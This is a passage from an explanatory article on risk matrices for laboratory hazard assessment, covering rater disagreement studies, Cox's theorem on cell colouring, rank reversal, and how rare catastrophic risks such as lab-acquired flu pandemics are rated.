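| Most probable result, a burn that needs a doctor | 3 (1 in 625) | 2 | 6 |
| Burns that need hospital care | 2 (about 1 in 2,900) | 3 | 6 |
| Permanent disability | 1 (1 in 20,000) | 4 | 4 |
| Worst result, a death | 1 (1 in 100,000) | 5 | 5 |
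| A death, paired with the likelihood of any fire | 3 (1 in 500) | 5 | 15 |

The last row repeats the mistake of pairing the likelihood of a needle prick with the severity of an infection, which is easy to make on a form with one box for the hazard and one for its consequence. The four rows above it are accurate but leave out most of the risk. The most probable result accounts for only 8% of the expected harm from fires, and the five deaths account for half. Splitting the fire into its possible results also makes it look safer, since no single result scores above 6.

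Gloucestershire's rule of rating the usual outcome suits frequent, well-recorded accidents such as hospital falls. Staff can check the usual outcome against incident reports, and if they rated the worst case instead, almost every hazard on the ward would be rated potentially fatal and the severity scale would no longer separate them. In a laboratory trying a new reaction, the rule can leave out the worst case, which is the outcome a reviewer most needs to know about.

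Rating the worst credible result raises a different problem, because people disagree about what is credible. One reviewer may choose the death of the student and another a fire that spreads through the building. The laboratory could set a rule, for example that a result is credible if it has happened in comparable work or if someone can describe each step that leads to it. The simplest solution is to give the fire two lines on the form, one for the usual result and one for the worst credible result, each with its own likelihood. Users of the American Chemical Society's template for operating procedures already describe both results in words.

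### How far raters agree

Vague words, unstated units and a free choice of which outcome to rate should all make raters disagree, and they do disagree when researchers give several people the same hazard. In *Are We Objective?*, Kosovac, Davidson and Malano (2019) surveyed 77 professionals at four Melbourne water authorities, all of whom made decisions about water projects and had done risk assessments before. Each scored seven fictional projects with their own employer's matrix in front of them. The researchers converted all the scores to a common scale with a maximum of 25.

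| Project | Average score | Lowest and highest score | Range that holds about two-thirds of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a pipe along a busy road | 6.7 | 1 and 20 | 3.2 to 10.3 |
| Building a pump station | 10.0 | 1 and 20 | 4.8 to 15.2 |
| A new water treatment method that uses radiation | 12.6 | 1 and 25 | 6.6 to 18.7 |
| Recycling water for drinking | 13.7 | 2 and 25 | 7.3 to 20.2 |

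Pipe replacement is routine work for these raters, yet they disagreed about whether its risk was low, medium or high. With 77 raters, one unusual answer can widen the gap between the lowest and highest scores, so the last column is a better guide to how much they disagreed. That column comes from a statistical model that doesn't fit perfectly. For drinking recycled water, the model's range for about 95% of scores goes up to 29, on a scale that ends at 25. The average scores do look sensible, with the familiar task of pipe replacement lowest and drinking recycled water highest.

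Provan and Rae admire parts of the study, especially its use of people who make these decisions in practice. However, each project description was only a couple of paragraphs long, so participants had to fill in the missing details, and they had to give a single score to a whole project. Replacing a pipe involves digging, heavy lifting and traffic, and two people thinking of different parts would naturally give different scores. Provan and Rae also consider the statistics "a little bit dodgy". They still accept the main result, because the scores for every project remained widely spread within a single organisation, even without the outliers.

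Thin descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because Carvalho and Melo, in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, gave their raters far more detail. They used pictures and videos to describe six risks from an airbag factory, including a fall, a crushing injury and a forklift collision. The 44 analysts, mostly ergonomists and engineers, rated every risk with four matrix methods, and 39 of them did it again five months later.

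Carvalho and Melo measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Most results were under 0.6, which they counted as low, both between different analysts and between the same analyst's ratings five months apart. Experience and academic background made no clear difference, although some of the groups were small, including one of only five people. The four methods also gave significantly different risk levels for the same hazard.

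In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) looked at hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazard, and the ratings stayed widely scattered even after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt conclude that the differences come from people's worldviews and beliefs, which assessors seldom state. If they are right, more training in the matrix won't help much. But the analysts' ratings in the factory study changed over five months, and worldviews rarely change that fast, so some of the disagreement must be inconsistency, which is easier to reduce.

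Hospital guidance does little to make raters consistent. Kaya, Ward and Clarkson (2019), in *A Review of Risk Matrices Used in Acute Hospitals in England*, found a large variety of matrices in hospitals' written policies, often with too little guidance on how to use them. *Evaluation of the formal risk assessment practice in hospitals in England* (2021) found that the policies of 100 hospitals defined "risk" in various ways, often as an undesired event rather than a combination of likelihood and severity. Both studies examined documents, so they show why ratings might differ between hospitals but not by how much.

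None of these raters worked in a research laboratory, where people might agree more or less than they did. A chemist knows their own reaction far better than an engineer knows a fictional pump station. But the water engineers' ratings of a pipe replacement ranged from low to high even though they had dealt with similar replacements for years, and people have less shared experience to draw on when they rate a new reaction.

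### The pull to the middle and the interested rater

Raters share some biases. One is a tendency to choose ratings near the middle of the scale, which Thomas and colleagues looked for in oil industry papers. Pickering and Cowley cite research from 1951 that found the same tendency in answers to survey questions. People also tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

Suppose the student in the worked example raises every rating of 1 to 2, lowers every 5 to 4 and lowers the cut's likelihood from 4 to 3. The cut then scores 3 × 2 = 6, the explosion 2 × 4 = 8 and the fire still 9. The explosion now scores two points more than the cut, although its expected harm is ten times that of the cut.

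The student also wants to do the experiment. Pickering and Cowley describe "reverse engineering", in which someone adjusts the likelihood or severity to reach the score they need. If a score of 9 means an extra review, the student can lower it to 6 by rating the fire as slightly rarer than 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 500. Disproving that estimate would take well over a thousand runs. The student needn't be dishonest to do this, since anyone who has planned an experiment for months is likely to find reasons why it will go well.

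Personal interest can also raise a rating. Pickering and Cowley note that people with a stake in the outcome often exaggerate losses, and the student is directly exposed to the hazard. The supervisor may be a less reliable judge than the student in this respect, because he or she benefits from the results and is usually in another room when the student heats the mixture. Usually the student rates the hazard and the supervisor checks the rating, so the second opinion is not independent. Someone from another group would have no stake in the project but would know less about the chemistry. It is probably best for the student to supply the facts and for someone else to give a rating as well.

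### What reduces the disagreement

Printing numbers beside the words has the best evidence. In the experiment by Budescu and colleagues, putting numerical ranges in the sentences cut the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. A table of definitions helped much less. Volunteers who could open it gave ranges that fit entirely within the official ones 13.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for those who had no table. A laboratory should therefore print "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100" next to "possible" on the form, not in an appendix. Numbers helped most with extreme terms. In the 24-country study, according to Fordham University, they doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme ones.

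Even when categories are defined with numbers, 41% of the estimates fall outside the range. Numbers help people agree on what a category means, but they don't settle which category a new reaction belongs in. The Melbourne engineers had their employers' frameworks at hand, and Carvalho and Melo described every variable to their analysts, but the ratings in both groups were still scattered. Gloucestershire Hospitals asks anyone who scores a likelihood of 5 whether incident reports really are coming in every week. A laboratory could, for example, ask anyone who scores a 1 how many comparable runs they know about.

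Several people can also rate the hazard separately before they discuss it. Averaging their scores cancels some of the random error. In the Melbourne figures, about two-thirds of individual scores for the pipe replacement fell between 3.2 and 10.3. If panels of four rated it independently and averaged their scores on the square-root scale that Kosovac and colleagues used, about two-thirds of the panel averages would fall between 4.6 and 8.2, which is half the spread on that scale. This takes three more people a few minutes each. Averaging won't remove an error that all four share, such as a habit of choosing scores near the middle.

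The ratings need to be independent for this to work. In a meeting, the professor often speaks first, and a new student is unlikely to say that the professor's 2 should be a 4. If everyone writes down a number beforehand, the group can see the gap and ask about it. Often the two people will have rated different events or different units, which they can fix quickly. If they still disagree, the form should keep both numbers, because averaging a 2 and a 4 into a 3 hides the disagreement.

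A reviewer can state a range instead of a single category. Budescu and colleagues recommend making the range as wide as the uncertainty, so that one "likely" might stand for 66% to 85% and another for 80% to 90%. Their volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. For the explosion, the student might say that the chance is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000 per run. That covers the two lowest likelihood bands, so the score is either 5 or 10. The fire scores 9, so the safety officer can see from the range that the scores don't establish which of the two is worse.

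Budescu and colleagues also recommend that writers explain where the uncertainty comes from, such as too little data or a poorly understood process, though they haven't tested this advice. An explanation would help on a laboratory form because the matrix treats every likelihood of 1 alike. One hazard may get a 1 because the department has done tens of thousands of similar runs without an accident, and another because nobody could think of a way for it to happen. Beside the explosion, the student could write that no one has heated this mixture above 10 grams and that the estimate rests on a calculation of the heat it would release. A safety officer would then know to ask for a small test run or for the calculation.

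## Colouring the cells and ranking the hazards

The matrix in the worked example shows only scores, but many organisations also colour the cells. In the oil industry, according to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, green generally means that a risk is acceptable, yellow that someone should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red that it is unacceptable without further precautions. The designer picks the colours before anyone rates a hazard. Busy readers may look only at the colours, so a badly coloured cell can mislead them even if the student's ratings are accurate.

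Krisper complains that designers often choose arbitrary score thresholds for simplicity, for example by counting scores from 1 to 5 as low, 6 to 10 as medium and 11 to 15 as high. Cox worked out which colourings agree with the actual sizes of the risks. Very few do, and for a 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 matrix with three colours there is only one.

### Three conditions for the colours

Cox measured the size of a risk as its likelihood multiplied by its severity. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post that explains his proofs, graphs both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, with severity along the bottom and likelihood up the side. Every hazard is a point on the graph, and every cell of the matrix is a rectangle containing many points.

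Let p be the likelihood, s the severity and R = p × s the risk. Hazards with the same R lie on a curve. The curve for R = 0.2, for example, passes through severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.5, and through severity 0.8 and likelihood 0.25. It slopes downwards because a more severe harm has to be less likely for the product to stay the same. Cell borders are vertical or horizontal, so they can't follow these curves, and every cell contains risks of different sizes.

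No colouring can therefore match the risks exactly. Cox set three more modest conditions:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak consistency | Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell | If x is in a red cell and y is in a green cell, R(x) > R(y) |
| Betweenness | If likelihood and severity both rise gradually, the colour can't jump straight from green to red | A line from a green point (p₁, s₁) to a red point (p₂, s₂), with p₂ > p₁ and s₂ > s₁, passes through a cell of another colour |
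| Consistent colouring | Risks of the same size have the same colour, at least when they are very large or very small | A cell is red if it contains a red curve and no green curve, and green if it contains a green curve and no red curve |

A curve counts as red if it passes through at least one red cell and no green cells, and green if it passes through at least one green cell and no red cells. Yellow cells can contain a mixture, because no colouring could satisfy a rule that also covered yellow.

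### Which cells can be red or green

Under weak consistency alone, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose a 5 by 5 matrix has bands of equal width, with the middle cell coloured green and the cell to its right coloured red. Both cells cover likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6, and they meet at severity 0.6. A hazard in the green cell with likelihood 0.59 and severity 0.59 has a risk of 0.35, while a hazard in the red cell with likelihood 0.41 and severity 0.61 has a risk of 0.25. This violates weak consistency because the green hazard has the higher risk.

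The same thing happens at any shared edge. The equal-risk curve through the edge's midpoint slopes downwards, so it crosses from one cell into the other and leaves part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Every hazard in that part of the green cell has a higher risk than every hazard in that part of the red cell. A matrix that has both red and green cells therefore needs at least one more colour to separate them.

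Weak consistency also keeps red out of the bottom row and the left-hand column. Suppose the designer colours the bottom right cell red. This cell covers likelihoods from 0 to 0.2 and severities from 0.8 to 1, so it includes a hazard with likelihood 0.001 and severity 0.9, whose risk is 0.0009. The green cell in the bottom left corner includes a hazard with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.1, whose risk is 0.01, about eleven times as much. The same problem arises in every cell of the bottom row, because likelihoods there can be close to zero, and in every cell of the left-hand column, because severities there can be close to zero.

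The other two conditions settle the remaining cells. This is the 3 by 3 matrix that satisfies all three, with the range of risks in each cell:

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 0.33 | Severity 0.33 to 0.67 | Severity 0.67 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 to 1 | Green (0 to 0.33) | Yellow (0.22 to 0.67) | Red (0.44 to 1) |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Green (0 to 0.22) | Yellow (0.11 to 0.44) | Yellow (0.22 to 0.67) |
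| 0 to 0.33 | Green (0 to 0.11) | Green (0 to 0.22) | Green (0 to 0.33) |

Consistent colouring makes every cell in the bottom row and left-hand column green, because no risk there exceeds 0.33 and the red cell starts at 0.44. The yellow cells beside the red one contain some risks as small as those in green cells and some as large as those in the red cell. No risk in the middle cell exceeds the smallest red one, but betweenness requires the cell to be yellow, because if it were green, a hazard could move diagonally from green to red in a single step.

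Under the theorem, larger matrices have an all-green bottom row and left-hand column, and no red in the row and column next to them. In a 4 by 4 matrix, the four cells in the top right corner are red and the other five outside the green row and column are yellow. Krisper reports two possible colourings for a 5 by 5 matrix. In the 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 versions, the colour depends only on the lower of the two ratings, so a rating of 1 for either likelihood or severity makes the cell green.

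Few designers seem to follow these rules. UMBC's matrix, for example, has "high" cells in the middle row and the middle column, where the theorem allows no red. UMBC doesn't say that its categories are equal thirds of a scale, though, so the theorem may not apply. According to JPT's summary of a study of the oil industry by Thomas and colleagues, most of the papers they examined did not assign colours consistently, and some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

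### What the theorem assumes about the axes

The rule that red and green cells can't touch holds whenever risk rises with both likelihood and severity, because the equal-risk curves then slope downwards however much the designer stretches the axes. The rule about the bottom row and the left-hand column also requires both axes to start at zero, and the exact colour pattern in the table above requires bands of equal width as well.

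Laboratories rarely use equal bands, with good reason. With five equal bands, the lowest likelihood band would cover everything from 0 to 20% per run. The cut, the fire and the explosion in the worked example would all fall in that band, so all three would have to be green under the theorem. The matrix would satisfy all of Cox's conditions but would not distinguish between the three hazards.

The worked example uses steps of a factor of ten instead. Its lowest likelihood category, "below 1 in 10,000", still reaches down to zero, so no cell in the bottom row can be red, even the one for the deadliest accidents. But its severity scale starts at 1, for a first-aid injury. The cell for frequent first-aid injuries covers expected harms from 0.1 to 1 per run, none of them near zero, so the argument for keeping red out of the left-hand column doesn't apply.

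### How often the colours settle which risk is larger

Colours that satisfy weak consistency can still leave most pairs of hazards unranked. In Cox's simplest illustration, a 2 by 2 matrix, the cell for high likelihood and high severity is red, the cell for low likelihood and low severity is green, and the other two are yellow. If likelihood and severity are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable, a quarter of all hazards are red, a quarter are green and half are yellow.

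If two hazards are picked at random, a reader can be sure from the colours which has the larger risk only if one is red and the other green. The chance of that is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight. In another 37.5% of pairs, both hazards have the same colour, so the reader can only guess. In the remaining half, one hazard is yellow and the other is red or green, and ranking them by colour may be wrong. For example, a yellow hazard with likelihood 0.95 and severity 0.45 has a risk of 0.43, while a red one with 0.55 for both has a risk of 0.30.

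One in eight is a low figure, and Cox writes in the abstract that typical matrices may do even worse, correctly and unambiguously comparing fewer than 10% of random pairs. But both figures count only pairs that the colours are certain to rank correctly. Under the same assumptions, the green hazard is larger in about 17% of green-yellow pairs, and the yellow hazard is larger in about 2% of yellow-red pairs. Over all pairs, the colours give the right order about 58% of the time, the wrong order about 5% of the time and no order in the rest. So when likelihood and severity are unrelated, even this crude matrix ranks hazards much better than a coin toss.

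### When the severe harms are the rare ones

In practice, likelihood and severity are often related. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect more severe harms to be rarer in many, if not most, of the situations where people use a matrix, because organisations have worked hardest to prevent their worst accidents. Laboratories do the same, for example by installing blast shields where an explosion is possible. The three hazards in the worked example show the same negative correlation, since the cut is the most likely and least severe and the explosion is the least likely and most severe.

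Cox showed that negative correlation can make the colours worse than useless. Keep the same 2 by 2 matrix, but suppose that every hazard's likelihood is exactly 0.75 minus its severity. Here are five such hazards:

| Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Yellow |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Yellow |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Green |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Green |
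| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Yellow |

Hazards with severities between 0.25 and 0.5 are green (low), and their risks run from 0.125 to 0.141. All the others are yellow (medium), and their risks are at most 0.125. So every medium risk is smaller than every low one, apart from a tie at the border. If the severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, a reader who ranks hazards by colour and tosses a coin when two share a colour will put about 28% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin for every pair.

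This result depends on where the hazards lie as well as on the correlation. When likelihood is a fixed total minus severity, risk is largest where the two are equal. With a total of 0.75, that point falls in the green cell. With a total of 1.25, it falls in the red cell, where risks run from 0.375 to 0.391, and no yellow risk is above 0.375. The colours then correctly rank red hazards above yellow ones, even though the correlation is just as strong.

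The 2 by 2 matrix is also easy to criticise because it can't satisfy Cox's own betweenness condition. Its green and red cells meet at the centre, so a hazard can move diagonally from one to the other without passing through yellow. The 3 by 3 matrix that satisfies the conditions never reverses the ranking of hazards whose likelihood is a fixed total minus their severity. Its colour depends on the lower of the two values, and for these hazards both that value and the risk are highest when likelihood and severity are equal.

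A matrix that satisfies the conditions can still misrank hazards when the middle ones have lower likelihoods than a straight line would give them. Suppose three hazards have severities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.95 and likelihoods of 0.95, 0.35 and 0.3, so that likelihood falls as severity rises, as before. The first and last hazards are green with a risk of 0.285 each, while the middle one is yellow with a risk of only 0.14. Satisfying the conditions therefore reduces the errors caused by negative correlation but does not eliminate them.

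Krisper calls neglecting correlations one of the most overlooked problems of risk matrices. Someone who has measured likelihoods and severities can look for a correlation and correct for it, but ordinal categories are usually too coarse to show one.

### Rank reversal

Rank reversal occurs when the smaller of two risks receives the higher rating, as happened to the medium risks in Cox's example. Cox also found it in Military Standard 882C, an earlier edition of the US standard that made the matrix popular. His fuel-leak example, which Krisper retells, compares a leak that spills an ounce five times an hour with one that spills 10 pounds once a week.

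Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category. An ounce of fuel does negligible damage, so the small leak is rated a medium risk. Ten pounds does marginal or even critical damage, so the weekly leak is rated a high risk. But at five ounces an hour, the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly leak.

The ranking goes wrong because the top category of the frequency scale gives the same rating to a weekly leak and to one that happens 840 times as often. The comparison also assumes that harm grows in proportion to weight. An ounce of fuel on concrete may evaporate before it reaches a drain, in which case 840 small spills could do less damage than one large one. Under the standard, a reviewer can avoid the error by treating the small leak as continuous and rating the damage from 52.5 pounds a week, but a reviewer who rates each spill separately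 will get the wrong ranking.

In the worked example, rank reversal affects the two hazards that matter most:

| Hazard | Likelihood per run × harm value | Expected harm per run | Score | Order by expected harm | Order by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut (A) | 1/20 × 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Fire (B) | 1/500 × 100 | 0.2 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Explosion (C) | 1/20,000 × 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The explosion's expected harm is two and a half times the fire's, but the fire's score is almost twice the explosion's.

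Colouring the cells doesn't remove the reversal. Suppose the laboratory colours scores up to 5 green, scores from 6 to 12 yellow and scores of 15 or more red. On the laboratory's own scales, this matrix satisfies weak consistency by a wide margin, since expected harm is at most 1 per run in every green cell and at least 10 in every red cell. But the fire is still yellow and the explosion green. Weak consistency only compares red with green, so it doesn't prevent reversals between yellow and either of the other two.

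The matrix breaks the condition of consistent colouring. On the diagonal from frequent cuts to rare deaths, the two end cells are green and the three between them are yellow. Four of these five cells cover the same range of expected harm, from 0.1 to 1 per run, so consistent colouring would give at least those four the same colour.

### Whose harm values count

All these reversals are errors when judged by expected harm, which depends on the chosen harm values. The worked example gives a death a value of 10,000, and the explosion comes out worse than the fire as long as that value is above 4,000, or 40 serious injuries. Someone who thought a death was only as bad as 30 serious burn injuries would rank the fire as worse, as the matrix does. Few people would choose such a low figure, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the matrix ranks these two hazards wrongly, but calculation alone can't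 establish this.

Wall's main objection in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (2011) is that likelihood and outcome don't determine a risk until the decision maker has said how much they want to avoid each outcome. He argues that designers supply this missing information with colours and scores, which are meaningless unless they come from the decision maker.

Wall illustrates this by simulating the cost of doing nothing to protect a set of infrastructure from earthquakes over 20 years. He assumes a decision maker who feels losses more strongly than gains and counts any cost above a reference point as a loss. If the reference point is 20 on his cost scale, the decision maker expects to lose and should look for ways to reduce the risk. If it is above about 27.8, the decision maker has no significant risk to deal with, even though the earthquakes and costs are the same.

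Wall also looks at a US Army matrix whose designers printed a score in each coloured cell. An almost certain, serious event scores 3.8 and a highly likely, catastrophic one scores 4.0, but both cells are red. He takes the scores as a sign that the designers knew the colours didn't give enough information.

Such colours still have some meaning in a laboratory, because almost everyone agrees that a death is worse than a burn and a burn worse than a cut. That ordering is enough to rank many pairs of hazards, whatever the exact values. A person's preferences matter when one hazard is more likely and the other more severe. Negative correlation between likelihood and severity produces such pairs, so a laboratory has to choose harm values before it can say whether its colours rank them correctly.

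### A test on blood transfusions

Cox's examples are constructed, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. To test the matrix on real hazards, Vatanpour and colleagues chose infections from donated blood in Canada. Health agencies had worked hard to estimate how common these infections were after HIV and hepatitis C reached patients through transfusions.

They took figures from the Public Health Agency of Canada for 12 infections between 1987 and 1996. For most of them the frequency was the share of blood donors who carried the infection. They assigned each infection a severity from 10 for very mild to 100,000 for deadly, rising tenfold at each step, using criteria from the UK's National Health Service. Then they placed the infections in a matrix with four colours and compared the colours with frequency multiplied by severity. These are six of the 12:

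| Infection | Frequency | Severity | Risk | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Yellow (medium) |
| Cytomegalovirus | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | Yellow (medium) |
| TT virus | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Green (low) |
| Hepatitis G | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | Green (low) |
| HIV | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 | Green (low) |
| Bacterial contamination | 0.000026 | 100 | 0.003 | Green (low) |

The negative correlation was strong, with a Spearman's correlation of −0.81. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The "low" colour covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range and a severe case of range compression. But the matrix ranked no pair of infections in the wrong order. Both yellow infections had larger risks than all ten green ones, so the colours put 20 of the 66 possible pairs in the right order and left the other 46 tied.

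This wasn't a hard test. No infection landed in the two highest colours, probably because blood services had already dealt with the worst risks, and the only yellow infections were the two most frequent. Vatanpour and colleagues recognised the problem, so they fitted a curve to the 12 infections and used it to create four artificial hazards with frequencies between roughly 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 100, where they had no real ones. Two of these came out yellow, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5. The green TT virus had a larger risk than either, at 3 by the data and 10 by the fitted curve. The reversals Cox predicted therefore appeared only when the comparison included artificial hazards.

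The two artificial hazards that caused the reversals also came from the upper end of the range that the curve allowed for a new hazard. They are plausible, but no real infection in the data resembles them. The test therefore shows that reversals can happen with realistic numbers, though not how common they are, since 12 infections from one country are too few and the hazards that caused the reversals were artificial.

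The study also pairs figures for two different events, the chance that a donor has an infection and the severity of the illness it can cause. Nine in ten donors carried the Epstein-Barr virus, but that doesn't mean that nine in ten transfusions make someone ill. This mismatch probably overstates the risk of common viruses, including both yellow infections. If the true risks of those two were much smaller, the real data might have contained a reversal after all.

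Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that the theoretical concern is valid but of limited practical scope in their data. They don't want organisations to abandon the matrix entirely, and say they have no workable alternative for hazards whose frequency and severity are unknown in advance. They ask users to consider whether the severe harms are likely to be the rare ones and, where data exist, to fit a curve as the study did and look for anomalies. The results should be only one input to a decision.

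### How often Cox's conditions occur

People disagree about how much Cox's results matter in practice. Julian Talbot, who writes on risk management, admires the article and considers its findings mainly valid within its scope, but he thinks the scope is narrow. He compares such studies with laboratory tests of a drug's lethal dose, which don't reflect how people use the drug. He argues that a poorly defined matrix studied without its inputs doesn't reflect real results.

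He has a point about the 2 by 2 matrix, since no laboratory described so far uses one. UMBC's matrix has nine cells and FAO's has 25. It is also unrealistic to assume that all likelihoods and severities are equally probable, or that likelihood is always exactly 0.75 minus severity. But poor design occurs outside textbooks too. The fuel leak example comes from a military standard, and Thomas and colleagues found inconsistent colours in papers that recommended the matrix as a best practice.

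Primatech, a process safety company, takes a position between the two. It calls rank reversal one of the most significant flaws of risk matrices and warns that even experienced users need considerable care. It also says that designers can avoid reversals if they know which model of risk the matrix is based on and map the severity and likelihood levels to the risk levels accordingly. In the worked example, giving every cell on the diagonal the same colour would stop the fire from outranking the explosion. But such a mapping can't order two risks of different sizes within the same cell.

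Negative correlation seems to be common. Eight to Late also makes this point, noting that many projects face a mixture of frequent minor problems and rare serious ones. Levine, whom Vatanpour and colleagues quote, is less critical than Cox. He considers matrices often uninformative but only occasionally misleading for negatively correlated hazards, and he recommends logarithmic scales. The blood data fit his view, since the colours tied most of the infections and put none in the wrong order. Ball and Watt accept that matrices can rank risks wrongly, but they mainly object to treating the colours as decisions.

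Many people who cite Cox leave this problem out. Vatanpour and colleagues found that in the six years after his article, writers on public health had taken little notice of it. Pickering and Cowley's long critique of matrices cites Cox but doesn't discuss negative correlation, and Hubbard and Evans, in their critique, cite him only on range compression and the loss of detail.

A laboratory can check which rankings on its own form to trust without knowing any probabilities. If one hazard is rated higher than another on both scales, the matrix almost certainly ranks them in the right order, as with UC San Diego's needle before and during use. If one hazard is more likely and the other more severe, the right order depends on how much more likely and how much more severe, which the ratings don't record. All three pairs in the worked example are like this, so the student would need at least a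 rough estimate of the probabilities to rank any of them.

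## Rare catastrophic outcomes

Rough estimates are hardest to make for accidents that almost never happen, and the worst accidents are usually among them. A matrix puts all rare, severe accidents in one cell, where the lowest likelihood category meets the highest severity category. In the worked example, that cell holds the explosion. Both categories are open-ended. "Death", for example, covers the death of one student or of any number of people.

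### A fourth hazard in the corner

Suppose the review finds a fourth hazard, D. Once in a million runs, the explosion ruptures a tank of toxic gas next door, and the gas kills 10,000 people in the surrounding streets. Few chemistry departments could cause a disaster on that scale, but the example is relevant to any that could. If each death counts as 10,000, as before, the harm value is 100 million.

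| Hazard | Likelihood per run | Harm value | Expected harm per run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut (A) | 1 in 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Fire (B) | 1 in 500 | 100 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Explosion (C) | 1 in 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Toxic cloud (D) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100 | 5 |

The toxic cloud and the explosion share a cell, although the cloud has 200 times the expected harm. The fire scores almost twice as high as the cloud but has one five-hundredth of its expected harm. These comparisons assume that 10,000 deaths are exactly 10,000 times as bad as one, but the ranking doesn't depend much on that assumption. The cloud would be level with the explosion only if 10,000 deaths were no worse than 50.

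The laboratory could extend its scales by adding four severity levels, for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, and two likelihood levels at the bottom. The ratings for the cloud would then add up to 11, clearly ahead of 8 for the fire and the explosion and 7 for the cut. But the matrix would have 63 cells, its scales would still have limits, and the student would have to judge whether an accident that nobody has seen happens once in 100,000 runs or once in a million.

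Colour doesn't solve the problem either. Under Cox's conditions, no cell in the bottom row can be red. Green is also wrong once the cell contains hazard D, because the laboratory's red cells include expected harms as low as 10 per run, a tenth of the cloud's. This difficulty doesn't arise in Cox's proofs because his severity axis stops at 1.

Yellow is the only color left, so a designer must either rate a possible disaster as medium at most or break the conditions by coloring the corner red. Breaking them on purpose can be reasonable, because extra reviews are a much smaller harm than the thousands of deaths that might follow from a yellow rating.

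### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

Scientists have argued about one hazard in the low-likelihood, high-severity corner of the matrix. In the early 2010s, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The work was meant to help predict which wild viruses might start a pandemic. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker might start a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments of this kind.

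In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and estimated the risk from accident records. Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories working with dangerous agents at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, reported four staff infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In models, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of setting off uncontrolled spread. Multiplying these two probabilities gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

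The death toll estimate assumes that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of about 7 billion people, the range seen in past flu pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is roughly the death rate among people with confirmed H5N1. A pandemic would therefore kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. Multiplied by the estimated chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, this gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

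Lipsitch and Inglesby gave reasons these figures might be too high, such as containment better than the level 3 standard and the possibility that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread poorly among humans. They also gave reasons the figures might be too low. For instance, the four infections came only from level 3 laboratories, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also included laboratories at levels 2 and 4.

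Fouchier responded in January 2015 with an estimate for his own laboratory, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same records, noted that none of the four infections involved a virus, and then lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution in turn.

| Fouchier's reason | Adjustment | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *Chance that a worker catches the virus, per person per year* | | |
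| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | Starting point | Below 1 in 70,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | Divide by 10 | Below 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination, 65% effective | Multiply by 0.35 | About 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure, 80% effective | Multiply by 0.2 | About 1 in 10 million |
| *Chance that an infected worker passes it on* | | |
| Figure from earlier studies | Starting point | 5% to 60% |
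| Vaccinated and treated people shed less virus | Divide by 100 | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine leaves one contact instead of about 100 | Divide by 100 | 0.0005% to 0.006% |
| The altered virus spreads less well | Divide by 2 | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

For a laboratory that ten people could enter, Fouchier estimated less than one infection in a million years. At the top of his range, an infection that spread to someone else would happen about once in 33 billion years. He called this probability "negligible", since the Earth is about 5 billion years old. His estimate is about 40 million times lower than the one he was responding to.

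On the worked example's matrix, with likelihood counted per laboratory-year, this enormous disagreement changes the likelihood by only one row. A chance of 0.01% to 0.1% is the second-lowest likelihood category, so Lipsitch and Inglesby would choose the cell that scores 2 × 5 = 10, which is yellow. An injury that needs a doctor and happens in more than one run in ten has the same score. Fouchier would choose the corner cell, which scores 5 and is green. Even a reviewer who accepted that the work would cause at least 2,000 expected deaths a year would not get a red rating. If the form described its categories only in words, both sides could reasonably tick "rare" and "severe" and never discover that they disagreed.

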